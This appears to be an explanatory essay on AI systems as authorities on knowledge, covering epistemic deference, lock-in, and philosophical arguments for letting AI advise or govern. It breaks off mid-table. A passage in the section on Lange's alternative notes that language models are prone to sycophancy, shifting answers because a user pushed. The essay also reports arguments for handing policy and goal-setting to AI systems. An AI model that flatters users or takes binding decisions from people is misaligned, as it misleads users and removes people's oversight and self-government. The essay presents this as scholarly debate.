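# AI systems as authorities on shared knowledge, and the risk of entrenched control

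## What it means for an AI system to be an authority on knowledge

An AI system acts as an authority on knowledge when people accept a claim because the system made it. Most often, these systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as the summaries Google now shows above its search results. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as rivals to the search engine for questions that require combining several sources. Philosophers developed the vocabulary for discussing this kind of authority with doctors, teachers and governments in mind, and most of it applies to AI systems too.

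### From a list of sources to a single answer

A conventional search engine responds to a question with about ten links to separate web pages, and the reader works out an answer from them. A chatbot gives the answer itself, and so does Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of the results page. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked AI Overview whether the Spanish province of Soria borders the region of Navarre. It first stated as fact that Soria does not border Navarre. Five minutes later, and again a day later, it stated as fact that Soria does.

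The question belonged to a set, drawn from real chatbot conversations, that allows only the answers yes, no or mixed. Google's top ten links all gave the same answer for just 16% of the set. The rest includes questions where the only difference was between a mixed verdict and a plain yes, so the pages did not always contradict each other openly. Still, someone who reads an ordinary page of results will usually see some sign that the matter is unsettled. The five AI search systems compared gave one verdict each time, which was yes in 55% of cases, no in 19% and mixed in 26%, so they did not always hide disagreement. But when the researchers repeated the questions after five minutes, with the systems set to vary as little as possible, the verdict changed for between 9% and 27% of questions, depending on the system, which a person who asks only once cannot see.

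With a list of search results, the reader chooses which links to open, judges who wrote each page and why, compares the claims and decides when to stop. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. Part of the reader's work with a list is keeping track of where each claim came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. It lets people discount a source that has misled them before. In an interview in *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), Elise Silva, an information researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, called the ability to compare sources a "hard-won skill" and feared that people would lose it. Silva also granted that earlier technologies had raised the same worry and that people had coped.

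Traditional web search involved limited independent research, since the search engine chose and ranked the ten links and users rarely look past them, often stopping at the third. AI search also draws on a wider range of sources. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the web domains behind an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results, and that the AI systems' answers covered roughly as many of the relevant topics as the links did. Users of AI search lose sight of who claims what more than they lose coverage of the subject.

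### Being believed and deserving belief

A source has epistemic authority, or authority on matters of knowledge, when it is more likely to be right than you are, so that its saying something gives you reason to believe it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, in which a source is a recognised authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as forming true beliefs. The person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help with the goal, and the source must have that ability because it is in a substantially better position to know.

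Many patients may believe a quack who is in no better position to know than they are. People may also ignore a sound forecaster who is in a better position than they are. Only the better position bears on whether anyone *ought* to believe a source, however much people trust it.

The clauses about domain and time are important for AI because the same system can be an excellent source on one kind of question and a poor one on another. Kirsten and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, letting it decide for each question whether to search the web. It named the capitals of all 249 countries and territories on a list without searching once. But when asked what caused the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, which was then recent news, it showed some uncertainty but still wrongly reported that he was alive. It often failed in this way on fast-changing topics.

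Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an epistemic authority. Some, including Alvin Goldman, require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, and it is doubtful that a language model holds beliefs. Others, such as Rico Hauswald, require only that the source be in a better epistemic position and fulfill the function of an authority. Lange sides with the second group, arguing that AI systems so plainly serve as authorities already that we should drop the accounts that rule them out. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks people are mistaken to treat AI systems as authorities. Marchal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a safer argument. They set aside whether models have justified beliefs because what matters for ethics and safety is how the models affect people and other systems.

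People trust AI systems much more than is warranted. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, reviews some of the evidence. Kapania and colleagues found in 2022 that users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes. Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning.

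Part of the explanation may be how chatbots write. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts an AI-enabled washing machine with a chatbot, whose humanlike language seems to encourage people to rely on the text without checking the facts. The paper proposes that such trust is appropriate when users sufficiently understand what the technology does and what it cannot do. Calculator users pass this test easily, but few patients would pass it for their radiologist. As Lange points out, we routinely rely on doctors and lawyers while understanding little or nothing of their reasons. If that reliance is reasonable, then either a good track record can partly substitute for understanding, or institutions such as licensing bodies supply some of that understanding on the patient's behalf.

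### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Political authority is the right to make decisions that bind others, and someone can know best without having any. Suppose a patient will probably die within the year without an operation, and a surgeon tells them so. The patient has every reason to believe the surgeon, but if the patient is an adult of sound mind and still refuses, the surgeon may not operate. Being an authority on the diagnosis does not give the surgeon the right to decide for the patient, however accurate the surgeon is.

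Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgment is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. A diagnosis gives you reason to believe it because it is evidence of the truth, so you lose that reason once you learn that the doctor was reading someone else's scan. By contrast, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour binds drivers because the body that set it had the right to set one, so a driver who can show that 60 would have been just as safe must still slow down. Most theorists hold that legitimate commands give reasons of this second kind, which they call content-independent.

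Some philosophers reject the separation between theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe, and practical authority, which concerns what to do. Heidi Hurd and others have argued that the idea of practical authority is incoherent, and that political authorities can at most be experts on the duties people already have. On that view, an AI system that knew our duties better than any legislature would have a serious claim to be heeded. Joseph Raz keeps the two kinds of authority distinct but connects them. He argues that authority is normally justified when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Any argument that an AI system's competence gives it a right to rule will probably have to rely on this connection.

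Power is legitimate when someone holds it rightfully, not just effectively. The word also has a second sense, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber counted a regime as legitimate when the people living under it believed in it, whether or not they were right to. The two senses differ in the same way as deserving belief and being believed. A poll in which nearly everyone was content to let an AI system set their taxes would show legitimacy in Weber's sense, but would not by itself establish that the system had any right to set them.

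### Control over information, interpretation and decisions

Control over *information* is control over what people are told. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compares the sources retrieved by Google's ordinary search with those retrieved by its AI Overviews and its chatbot, Gemini. The AI systems were significantly less likely to retrieve popular websites or those of educational and governmental institutions, and they drew significantly more on websites that Google owns. Google may not have intended this, since a retrieval method can favor some sources without anyone designing it to. But one company's system still selects the sources, and users see only the result.

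Control over *interpretation* is control over what texts, laws and evidence are taken to mean, and it doesn't require hiding anything. Both parties to a contract can read it and still disagree about a word, and whoever supplies the accepted reading settles what they owe each other. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Stein et al., 2026) examines the practice of using a large language model instead of a human judge to supply that reading. In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion in an insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty*, proposing that courts consider using language models to help establish the ordinary meaning of legal language. Language Log's *LLMs for judicial interpretation of "ordinary meaning"* reproduces part of the opinion, including Newsom's remark that many readers would reflexively condemn the proposal.

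Control over *governance* is control over what is decided. On 2 September 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, make recommendations and follow up on whether ministers' decisions are carried out. Ministers still make the decisions, but they have much more control when they have the time and independent knowledge to reject a recommendation than when they approve whatever they receive.

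Different institutions can hold these kinds of control. For example, a search company may shape what millions of people read, while a court may decide cases on evidence it did not select. One system can also hold all three, if the minister who receives its recommendation also relied on it for the facts and the interpretation of the statute.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a set of beliefs, or one party's control, persists and resists correction even when there is good reason to change it. Persistence alone is not lock-in. For example, people have believed for centuries that the Earth goes round the Sun, but this belief is stable rather than locked in because they would give it up if good enough evidence turned against it.

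Popularity and market dominance do not qualify either, because a company can lose them. Almost everyone on the web used Microsoft's Internet Explorer in the early 2000s, but users moved to rival browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. An AI company with nine-tenths of the market could also lose its users if they can tell when its answers are bad and have an alternative to switch to. Lock-in begins when those conditions fail. John Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University who also spoke to Hendrix, worried that they might fail through a feedback loop in which AI leads people to believe something, they speak and act accordingly, and their words then go back into the model. After enough rounds, independent evidence that could expose a mistake becomes hard to find.

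Locked-in beliefs and locked-in control are separate dangers. A company could lose its lead while errors its systems spread remain in textbooks and in competitors' training data. A company can also keep control while its answers change. Google supplied both answers when its AI Overview reversed its verdict on Soria within five minutes.

### The two questions

As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Because AI is so widely used and so capable, it matters whether control over information, its interpretation and the decisions based on it could become concentrated and then permanent. It also matters whether an AI system's superior capability gives anyone a reason to believe it, or gives it a right to govern.

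Defenders of preemption hold that when an AI system is more reliable than you on a question, its judgment should replace your own reasons. Defenders of the total-evidence view would weigh its judgment alongside your reasons, perhaps very heavily. Advocates of AI epistocracy argue that an AI system should rule because it makes the best decisions. Defenders of democracy object that whoever makes binding decisions should be accountable to the people bound by them. Others object because they understand freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. Pessimists expect reliance on AI to fix beliefs in place and wear away the knowledge that people build and keep in common. Optimists expect better answers for far more people, and enough competition and outside checking to keep any one party's control temporary.

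## The case for believing AI systems that are more reliable than we are

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave preemption its best-known defence in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She was writing about people and institutions, including the Catholic Church, not AI. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates the thesis that an authority's belief is a reason for you to believe the same thing, and that it replaces your other relevant reasons "and is not simply added to them". On this view, if a dermatologist tells you that a mole is harmless, you should believe it because the dermatologist does. Your memory that the mole looked dark should no longer affect your confidence.

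Zagzebski argues for this thesis from self-trust, in steps that Baril sets out in a review of *Epistemic Authority*. Nobody can check their memory or eyesight without relying on memory and eyesight, so everyone has to trust their own faculties without proof. Other people's faculties are much like mine, so to be consistent I have to trust theirs to some degree. Some people are better placed than I am to answer certain questions. I should treat them as authorities when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out for myself.

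Baril doubts that trusting yourself commits you to trusting anyone else. Zagzebski's reason for self-trust is that a person without it would live in conflict with themselves, and it isn't obvious that trusting other people brings the same benefit. The inference from self-trust looks even weaker for AI systems, which don't work much like human minds. But Zagzebski also counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, and we don't trust those because they resemble us. The part of the argument that applies to machines is the last condition, that you do better by believing the source than by working things out alone.

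### Raz's service conception

Zagzebski took that condition from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, known as the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. Suppose two neighbours take a dispute over a fence to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the ruling on reasons that already apply to the neighbours, such as what the deeds say. Once the neighbours have accepted the ruling, they should act on it rather than on their own view of who was right, since otherwise there was no point in going to an arbitrator.

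A legislature can create a good reason to drive on the left where there was none before, but Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that nobody can create a good reason for belief in this way. If someone tells you that a bridge is safe but has no good reason to think so, they have given you only a misleading reason to believe it. An AI system's answer is therefore a good reason for belief only to the extent that something connects it to the truth. This difference between reasons for action and reasons for belief is also one obstacle to arguing that a system worth believing is entitled to rule.

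Keren still accepts preemption, and defends it by looking at how people criticise each other. If you tell a friend to take the climate scientists' word for something, you can't then complain that the friend didn't weigh all the evidence personally. Keren makes a similar argument about trust. Parents who install hidden cameras to watch the babysitter do not trust the babysitter, and in Keren's view a listener who checks a speaker's claim against everything else they know is taking the same kind of precaution. Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, replies that trust comes in degrees. A listener can take fewer precautions without giving them all up, and Keren's argument does not establish when giving them all up would be rational.

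### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is that it reduces mistakes. In a passage that Jäger quotes, Raz says that when I endorse a better judge's verdicts, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If I mix in my own judgment, I will sometimes disagree with the better judge, and I will usually be wrong when I do.

Suppose an AI system and a user answer the same yes-or-no questions. The system is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. Their errors are independent, so the user is just as likely to be wrong on questions the system gets wrong as on the rest. Only the system is right on 27% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3), and only the user is right on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). They therefore disagree on 34% of the questions, and the system is right on about 79% of those (27/34).

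A user might reason that, because the system is wrong in one of every five disagreements, they should side with themselves that often. If they choose those occasions on a hunch, they will be right 86% of the time, compared with 90% if they always followed the system.

The argument works only if the AI system is considerably more reliable than we are. Jäger remarks that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. On the same assumptions, the more reliable person would be right in only 53% of their disagreements, which is too small an advantage to justify discarding your own reasons.

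Another objection, from Keren, is that believing differs from buying shares because a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgment, while an investor must either sell or not. In the example, a user who suspended judgment in every disagreement would hold 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones per hundred questions, compared with 90 true and 10 false for a user who always defers. Giving up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good, which may well be so when the question is whether a mushroom is edible.

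Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgment too. If the authority says the evidence is inconclusive, you should withhold belief, and your record will still be better than if you had decided for yourself when to withhold. This is a good answer for a careful human expert, but for an AI system it holds only if the system reports uncertainty on roughly the questions where it is likely to be wrong.

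Preemption also leaves users with the wrong level of confidence in individual cases, even if the system is right 90% of the time overall. When the system and the user agree, they are right 63 times out of 66, or about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right 79% of the time. Someone who discards their own opinion will be 90% confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree with the system and too high when they disagree. A patient might reasonably accept surgery at 95% and ask for another scan at 79%. Jäger reports a more general version of this argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief together with a separate reason of your own supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

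Defenders of preemption would dispute this. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, illustrates their reasoning with an authority who is 78% confident of something that you are inclined to reject. If you weigh your reasons against the authority's, you will end up less than 78% confident, and so depart from the better judge's figure. But that figure is the best one available only if it already reflects what you know. The dermatologist's examination already covers whatever you saw when you glanced at the mole, but if you know that the mole has doubled in size since the appointment, you have important evidence that the dermatologist lacked.

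### Extending the argument to AI

Rico Hauswald extended the concept of epistemic authority to AI systems in 2025. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald noticed that people already defer to things that hold no beliefs or give no testimony, and therefore redefined an authority as anything whose output indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should adopt the belief it points to. This definition does not make Hauswald a preemptionist, and Jäger lists an earlier paper of Hauswald's among those that hold preemption is never the right response to an authority.

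Bell objects that the new definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so the definition would make them an authority on it, and authority would mean nothing more than reliability. Bell would keep the human concept and treat an AI system *as if* it were a person giving testimony, applying conclusions about human testimony to AI unless a known difference prevents it. This is a reasonable objection to the use of the word "authority", but it weakens the advice less. If you guess from the trunk that a tree is 60 years old and then count 80 rings, you should drop your guess, whether or not the rings are an authority.

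Lange extends preemption to AI in order to argue against it. Lange grants that the view looks even more attractive for AI than for people. Some specialised systems outperform human experts, don't get tired, and can improve much faster than a person can over a career. Lange adds that they work free of social and economic pressure, but this is harder to accept when a company trains and sells the system.

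### A system with a weak spot

A system that is right 90% of the time on average may be much less reliable on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose it reaches that average by being right 95% of the time on nine tenths of questions and only 45% of the time on the remaining tenth, perhaps questions about the past week's news. If a user can recognise the weak tenth, they can use their own judgment there, with their usual accuracy of 70%, and follow the system everywhere else. Their overall accuracy is then 92.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%), which is better than either could manage alone.

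Overruling the system helps only if the user can recognise the weak questions. Deciding a weak question alone raises the user's chance of being right from 45% to 70%, while deciding a strong one alone lowers it from 95% to 70%. Because both changes are 25 points, the user gains overall only if more than half of the questions they take back are weak. That is hard to achieve when strong questions outnumber weak ones nine to one. In every hundred questions, a user who notices 80% of the weak ones and wrongly suspects just 10% of the strong ones takes back eight weak questions and nine strong ones, and is right very slightly less often than if they had never overruled the system.

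| What the user does | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Decides every question alone | 70% |
| Always follows the system | 90% |
| Takes back a tenth of questions at random | 88% |
| Takes back 80% of the weak questions and 10% of the strong ones | 89.75% |
| Takes back exactly the weak tenth | 92.5% |

A less knowledgeable user has to be more selective to benefit from overruling the system. Someone who is right 60% of the time gains only 15 percentage points of accuracy by answering a question the system is weak on and loses 35 by answering one it is strong on, so the system must be weak on at least 70% of the questions they answer themselves for them to break even. The people who most need a reliable system are therefore also the most likely to lose accuracy by overruling it.

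Preemptionists can accept all of this. Authority is always limited to some domain, so they can say that the system has no authority over the weak tenth and that nobody ever had a reason to defer to it there. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption in roughly this way, using the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain night. You go outside that night and see no comet, though the sky is clear. They hold that once you have a method at least as good as the astronomer's, the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain and you may rely on your own eyes.

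Jäger points out that this reply has a strange consequence. If you go outside and *do* see the comet, you have also used a method as good as the astronomer's, so the astronomer would lose authority over the question by being proved right. The objection counts against how Constantin and Grundmann define a domain, but it doesn't affect what anyone should do about the weak tenth. Preemptionists and their critics give the same advice to a user who can recognise the weak tenth. They disagree over users who can't yet recognise it, and over how habits of deference affect a person's chances of learning.

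### Lange's objections to AI preemption

Lange argues that AI strengthens three standard objections to preemption. One is that preemption encourages uncritical deference, when the person consulting an authority may have a good reason that the authority has missed. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully calculated that a flight should pass over a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for Bocheński's plan.

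Lange thinks people can more easily tell that a human expert is fallible. An AI system's record of success may lead them to assume it has already taken account of whatever they know. A patient may not mention that they stopped taking a medicine last week, because it seems obvious that such a capable system would have thought of that. In the numerical example, a user who assumes this treats the weak tenth like everything else and stays at 90%.

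Lange also fears entrenchment, in which people become unable to question a source because it has shaped the judgment they would use to question it. The objection comes from Jennifer Lackey, who pointed out that someone raised among white supremacists will sincerely judge that the community's leaders are the most likely to be right and that, under the preemption thesis, that person should believe them. Jäger replies that such leaders are not in a better position to know, so they are not authorities and the thesis doesn't apply to them. This reply rescues the thesis but, as Jäger concedes, doesn't help people choose the right authorities.

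A user who defers on everything will struggle to notice a bad choice, because they form no opinion to compare with the system's. They never see where they disagree with it, so they never find out which tenth is weak. If the weak tenth grew to three tenths, the system's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, and this user would have no independent way to tell. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That overstates the case for chatbots, since GPT-4o showed some uncertainty but still wrongly reported that Ricky Hatton was alive.

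The remaining objection is that people lose their own grounds for what they believe. Jäger calls this unhinging proper bases. If you stop basing a belief on the good reasons you have for it, you lose something worth having, even if the belief is still true. Lange thinks AI makes the loss worse because a human expert can usually offer some explanation to replace those reasons, while many AI systems return only a verdict. That is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which will give reasons on request. Those reasons may help the user understand the subject even if they don't reflect how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

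Suppose that, after years of deferring, the accuracy of the user in the example drops from 70% to 50%. The benefit of answering the tenth of questions where the system is weak without its help then shrinks from 2.5 points to half a point, even if the user still recognises those questions perfectly. So deferring can be the best policy for each question and still do harm over many questions, because it erodes the user's ability to catch the system's mistakes. The track-record argument omits this effect because it compares the two parties' accuracy at a single moment.

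People also want more than accuracy from an authority. Jäger observes that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than replace those reasons with the teacher's conclusions. Zagzebski agrees that moral understanding, unlike moral belief, can't come from testimony alone. Understanding matters a good deal to a medical student but hardly at all to someone who wants to know tomorrow's weather.

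### Lange's alternative, and who could use it

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, which in practice becomes a rule of strong deference with four exceptions. Users should defer unless the question falls outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees, or they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider. In those cases, they should hold back or think again.

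Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers, and their own reasons have no further effect on what they believe. Preemptionists can accept most of the exceptions too, because preemption replaces the user's reasons about the question but not their reasons for thinking the source is reliable. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) examines the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. Unlike Lange's rule, a consistent total-evidence view would let the user's own opinion affect their confidence every time, as in the difference between 95% and 79%.

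Ordinary users would struggle to apply most of the exceptions to a general-purpose chatbot. A hospital can state that it validated a program on chest X-rays of adults, but a chatbot answers questions about anything, and nothing on the screen shows where it has been tested and found reliable. Past errors are also hard for a single user to see. Someone who checks ten of the example system's answers, chosen at random, against a perfect source has a 57% chance of finding no errors from the weak tenth. Most people check far fewer.

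A second opinion from another chatbot is easy to get but hard to interpret. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. If they disagree, the user should hold back under the rule, but the rule gives no way to choose between them. Consulting a human expert instead takes time and money.

The exception for new evidence is the one that ordinary people can use. Popowicz contrasts a layperson asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with a patient talking to a family doctor. The layperson knows nothing relevant that Higgs doesn't, but the patient knows how the pain feels, when it began, and whether they would accept a shorter life for a more comfortable one. Lange suggests that users with such knowledge should either give it to the system and ask again or weigh it themselves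 against the system's answer. Asking again is risky because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The system might change its answer because the new evidence was good, or only because the user pushed for a different one. Bell lists sycophancy among the features that affect when people may rely on language models.

In practice, people judge by style. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) review research showing that listeners take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a mock trial, jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, participants believed a highly confident eyewitness over a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. This shortcut is often sensible between people, since someone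 who knows a subject usually talks about it more easily. It fails if an AI system writes equally well when it is right and when it is wrong. A user who relied on style to decide when to doubt the system would then be choosing more or less at random, and would do worse than one who always deferred to it.

Lange admits that few current systems meet the standard for an artificial authority, which requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical trials. But a system can fall short of this standard and still be right far more often than the person using it. Someone who refused to defer to the example system because nobody had audited it, and decided everything alone, would see their accuracy drop from 90% to 70%. On a total-evidence view, they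 should still give its answers a lot of weight, but be less certain how much.

### Authority without understanding

All of this assumes that a machine can be an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that an expert must understand the subject, so high predictive accuracy is not enough to make a system an expert. Their account draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower. They argue that AI systems lack this understanding and the abilities that go with it. *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), says that such systems, including large language models, can hold only weak authority in certain contexts.

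Ferrario and colleagues attribute full authority to a person and a machine together. When a radiologist uses an imaging program skillfully, the two form what the researchers call a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. Patients would then owe their trust to the radiologist working with the program, not to the program itself. This account fits hospitals well, but it does not cover someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight, with no expert involved.

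Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, make a more specific objection. They take from Popowicz the idea that a doctor's authority comes from the practice of medicine and its methods, which look for causes. Medical AI finds statistical correlations, so they conclude that it belongs among the doctor's tools. The objection is weak when the question is whether a shadow on a scan is likely to be a tumour, which a correlation is enough to answer, but strong when the question is what to do about it. Suppose that doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, and those patients therefore die less often than others. A system trained on the hospital's records could accurately predict their lower death rate, but sending them home because of that prediction would be a fatal mistake.

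Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that a language model has no beliefs for anyone to defer to. It calculates which words are likely to come next, they say, and has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. They coin the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. The condition persists even when every answer is accurate.

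Later results have undercut some of their claims about what language models can do. They write that a model's handling of text involves no genuine reasoning, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Anyone who still denies that these systems reason needs a definition of reasoning that excludes such proofs. The claim about beliefs is harder to test, but the case for deference may not depend on it. A thermometer has no beliefs either, and we should still trust its reading over our own impression of the temperature.

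Their point about accurate answers is more serious because it concerns what happens to the person who asks, so making AI more reliable would not resolve it. Whether it is an objection depends on the question. Nobody is worse off for accepting the boiling point of ethanol without evaluating it themselves. But a voter who takes a ready-made opinion on immigration from a chatbot has missed something, even if the opinion is a good one, because we also want voters to have thought about the issue.

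In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that a machine can have authority without being an expert. They are responding to Boisseau (2026), who argued against the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. They reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They also reject the assumption that a thing must be either a scientific instrument or an expert, and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case that is both.

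If they are right, much of the disagreement with Ferrario and colleagues is about how much the word "authority" should imply. Both sides can agree that a system without understanding is sometimes worth believing, but they still disagree about what happens beyond familiar cases. An expert who understands why a treatment works can often tell when a new patient is an exception, while a reliable record shows only that the source did well on familiar kinds of cases. In the example, understanding might have warned the system about the tenth where it is weak.

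Trust raises a related difficulty. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) starts from the widely held view that scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust one another, and that only someone who can be held accountable for their actions should be trusted. An opaque AI system is not accountable to anyone. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) partly agrees with the philosopher Sam Baron, who holds that a good enough track record can justify trusting a system nobody can explain.

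*Of Opaque Oracles* argues, in reply to Koskinen, that relying on an opaque system doesn't require trust. Its example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had good grounds for relying on AlphaFold2 because they could compare its predictions with structures that other scientists had measured in the laboratory. The program also attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, which gives biologists a tested guide to where its predictions are weak. People who rely on a chatbot for news or medical advice seldom have a comparable way to check its answers or a tested guide to where they are weak.

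## The case for letting more capable AI systems govern

Citizens can't refuse a tax or a prison sentence the way a patient can refuse an operation, even from a good surgeon. The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) concludes in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that people have a right to competent government. Brennan thinks forcing people to submit to incompetent voters is as wrong as forcing them to submit to an incompetent surgeon.

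Brennan builds the argument on jury trials. Suppose jurors convict a defendant without having listened to the evidence, or because they believe a bizarre conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, and it would be unjust to enforce it even if it happened to be correct. The court could not justify it by pointing out that the same jurors had decided all their other cases well. Brennan thinks the same standard applies to elections, and argues as follows:

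1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions that incompetent or morally unreasonable people make, or that competent people make badly. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
2. Governments make decisions of this kind, and in a democracy voters choose who governs.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
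4. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust.
5. Letting only those who pass a test of competence vote may also be unjust, but it is less unjust and would probably lead to better policies.
6. If we have to choose between the two, we should restrict the vote.

Brennan cites research by Andrew Healy, who found that voters in the United States and elsewhere punish incumbent politicians for bad weather. He argues that a voting test would be only mildly unjust, comparing it with the voting age, which excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds. But a test might exclude some people for life, which a voting age does not. Brennan replies that almost anyone could pass with enough effort.

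Brennan is less sure about the consequences. Real officials would write and run the test, and the party in power might use it to disenfranchise its opponents. Brennan therefore suggests trying it first in one US state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

### From informed voters to AI

Brennan writes only about human voters, but the argument seems to extend to AI. If incompetent rule wrongs people, and an AI system could govern far more competently than any electorate or parliament, then keeping humans in charge may wrong the people they govern. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* rejects rule by the most competent in every form, but argues that the most popular objections to it do not apply to AI. For example, a common worry about Brennan's test is that the people who pass might mostly belong to one class or race and share its prejudices. Rule by an AI system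 would at least exclude everyone from power equally, although the system could have prejudices of its own.

The extension needs a further premise, because the competence principle sets a minimum standard and does not favour the best candidate. David Estlund objects that knowing more does not make anyone the boss, and Brennan relies on this minimum standard to reply that he is claiming only that incompetent people should not be bosses. A competent parliament does not become incompetent just because someone builds a better system.

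An advocate of AI rule could reply that the minimum rises as the alternatives improve. A surgeon who operated today with the methods of 1850 would be incompetent, although those methods were once the best available. Brennan's defence of the principle supports this reply. He argues that exposing people to undue risk is unjust, and whether a risk is undue depends partly on how easily we could avoid it.

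The principle also covers how someone reaches a decision, which poses a problem for AI systems. Brennan imagines a doctor who prescribes a drug because a witchdoctor read its name in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug is the right one. An AI system with an excellent record uses a much more reliable method. But if nobody can tell how it decided a particular case, nobody can rule out that it decided that case badly, and Brennan holds that good decisions in other cases do not justify a bad one to the person it affects.

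### Advising, deciding and setting the goals

An AI system could advise human decision-makers, make decisions within goals that people set, or set the goals as well. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes how a society might move from taking an AI system's advice to being ruled by it. In the scenario, a system called Landru uses data about the whole population to propose policies that are widely agreed to be far better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to adopt its proposals routinely. When one of them ignores its advice, with bad results, outraged citizens vote to let Landru make policy automatically. Slater argues that if good policy and responsiveness to public opinion were all that mattered, a society with such a system ought to use it.

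Slater thinks a community governs itself only if it also authorises its important decisions. An assistant who orders new furniture without permission wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have asked for it later. On this view, AI may draft policy as long as the community can understand the proposal and then authorise it, perhaps by a vote.

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further and defends letting AI make policy within goals that people choose. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for eventually letting AI systems choose the goals too.

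| What the AI system does | Defender | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Slater | Its advice is good, and people can understand it and turn it down |
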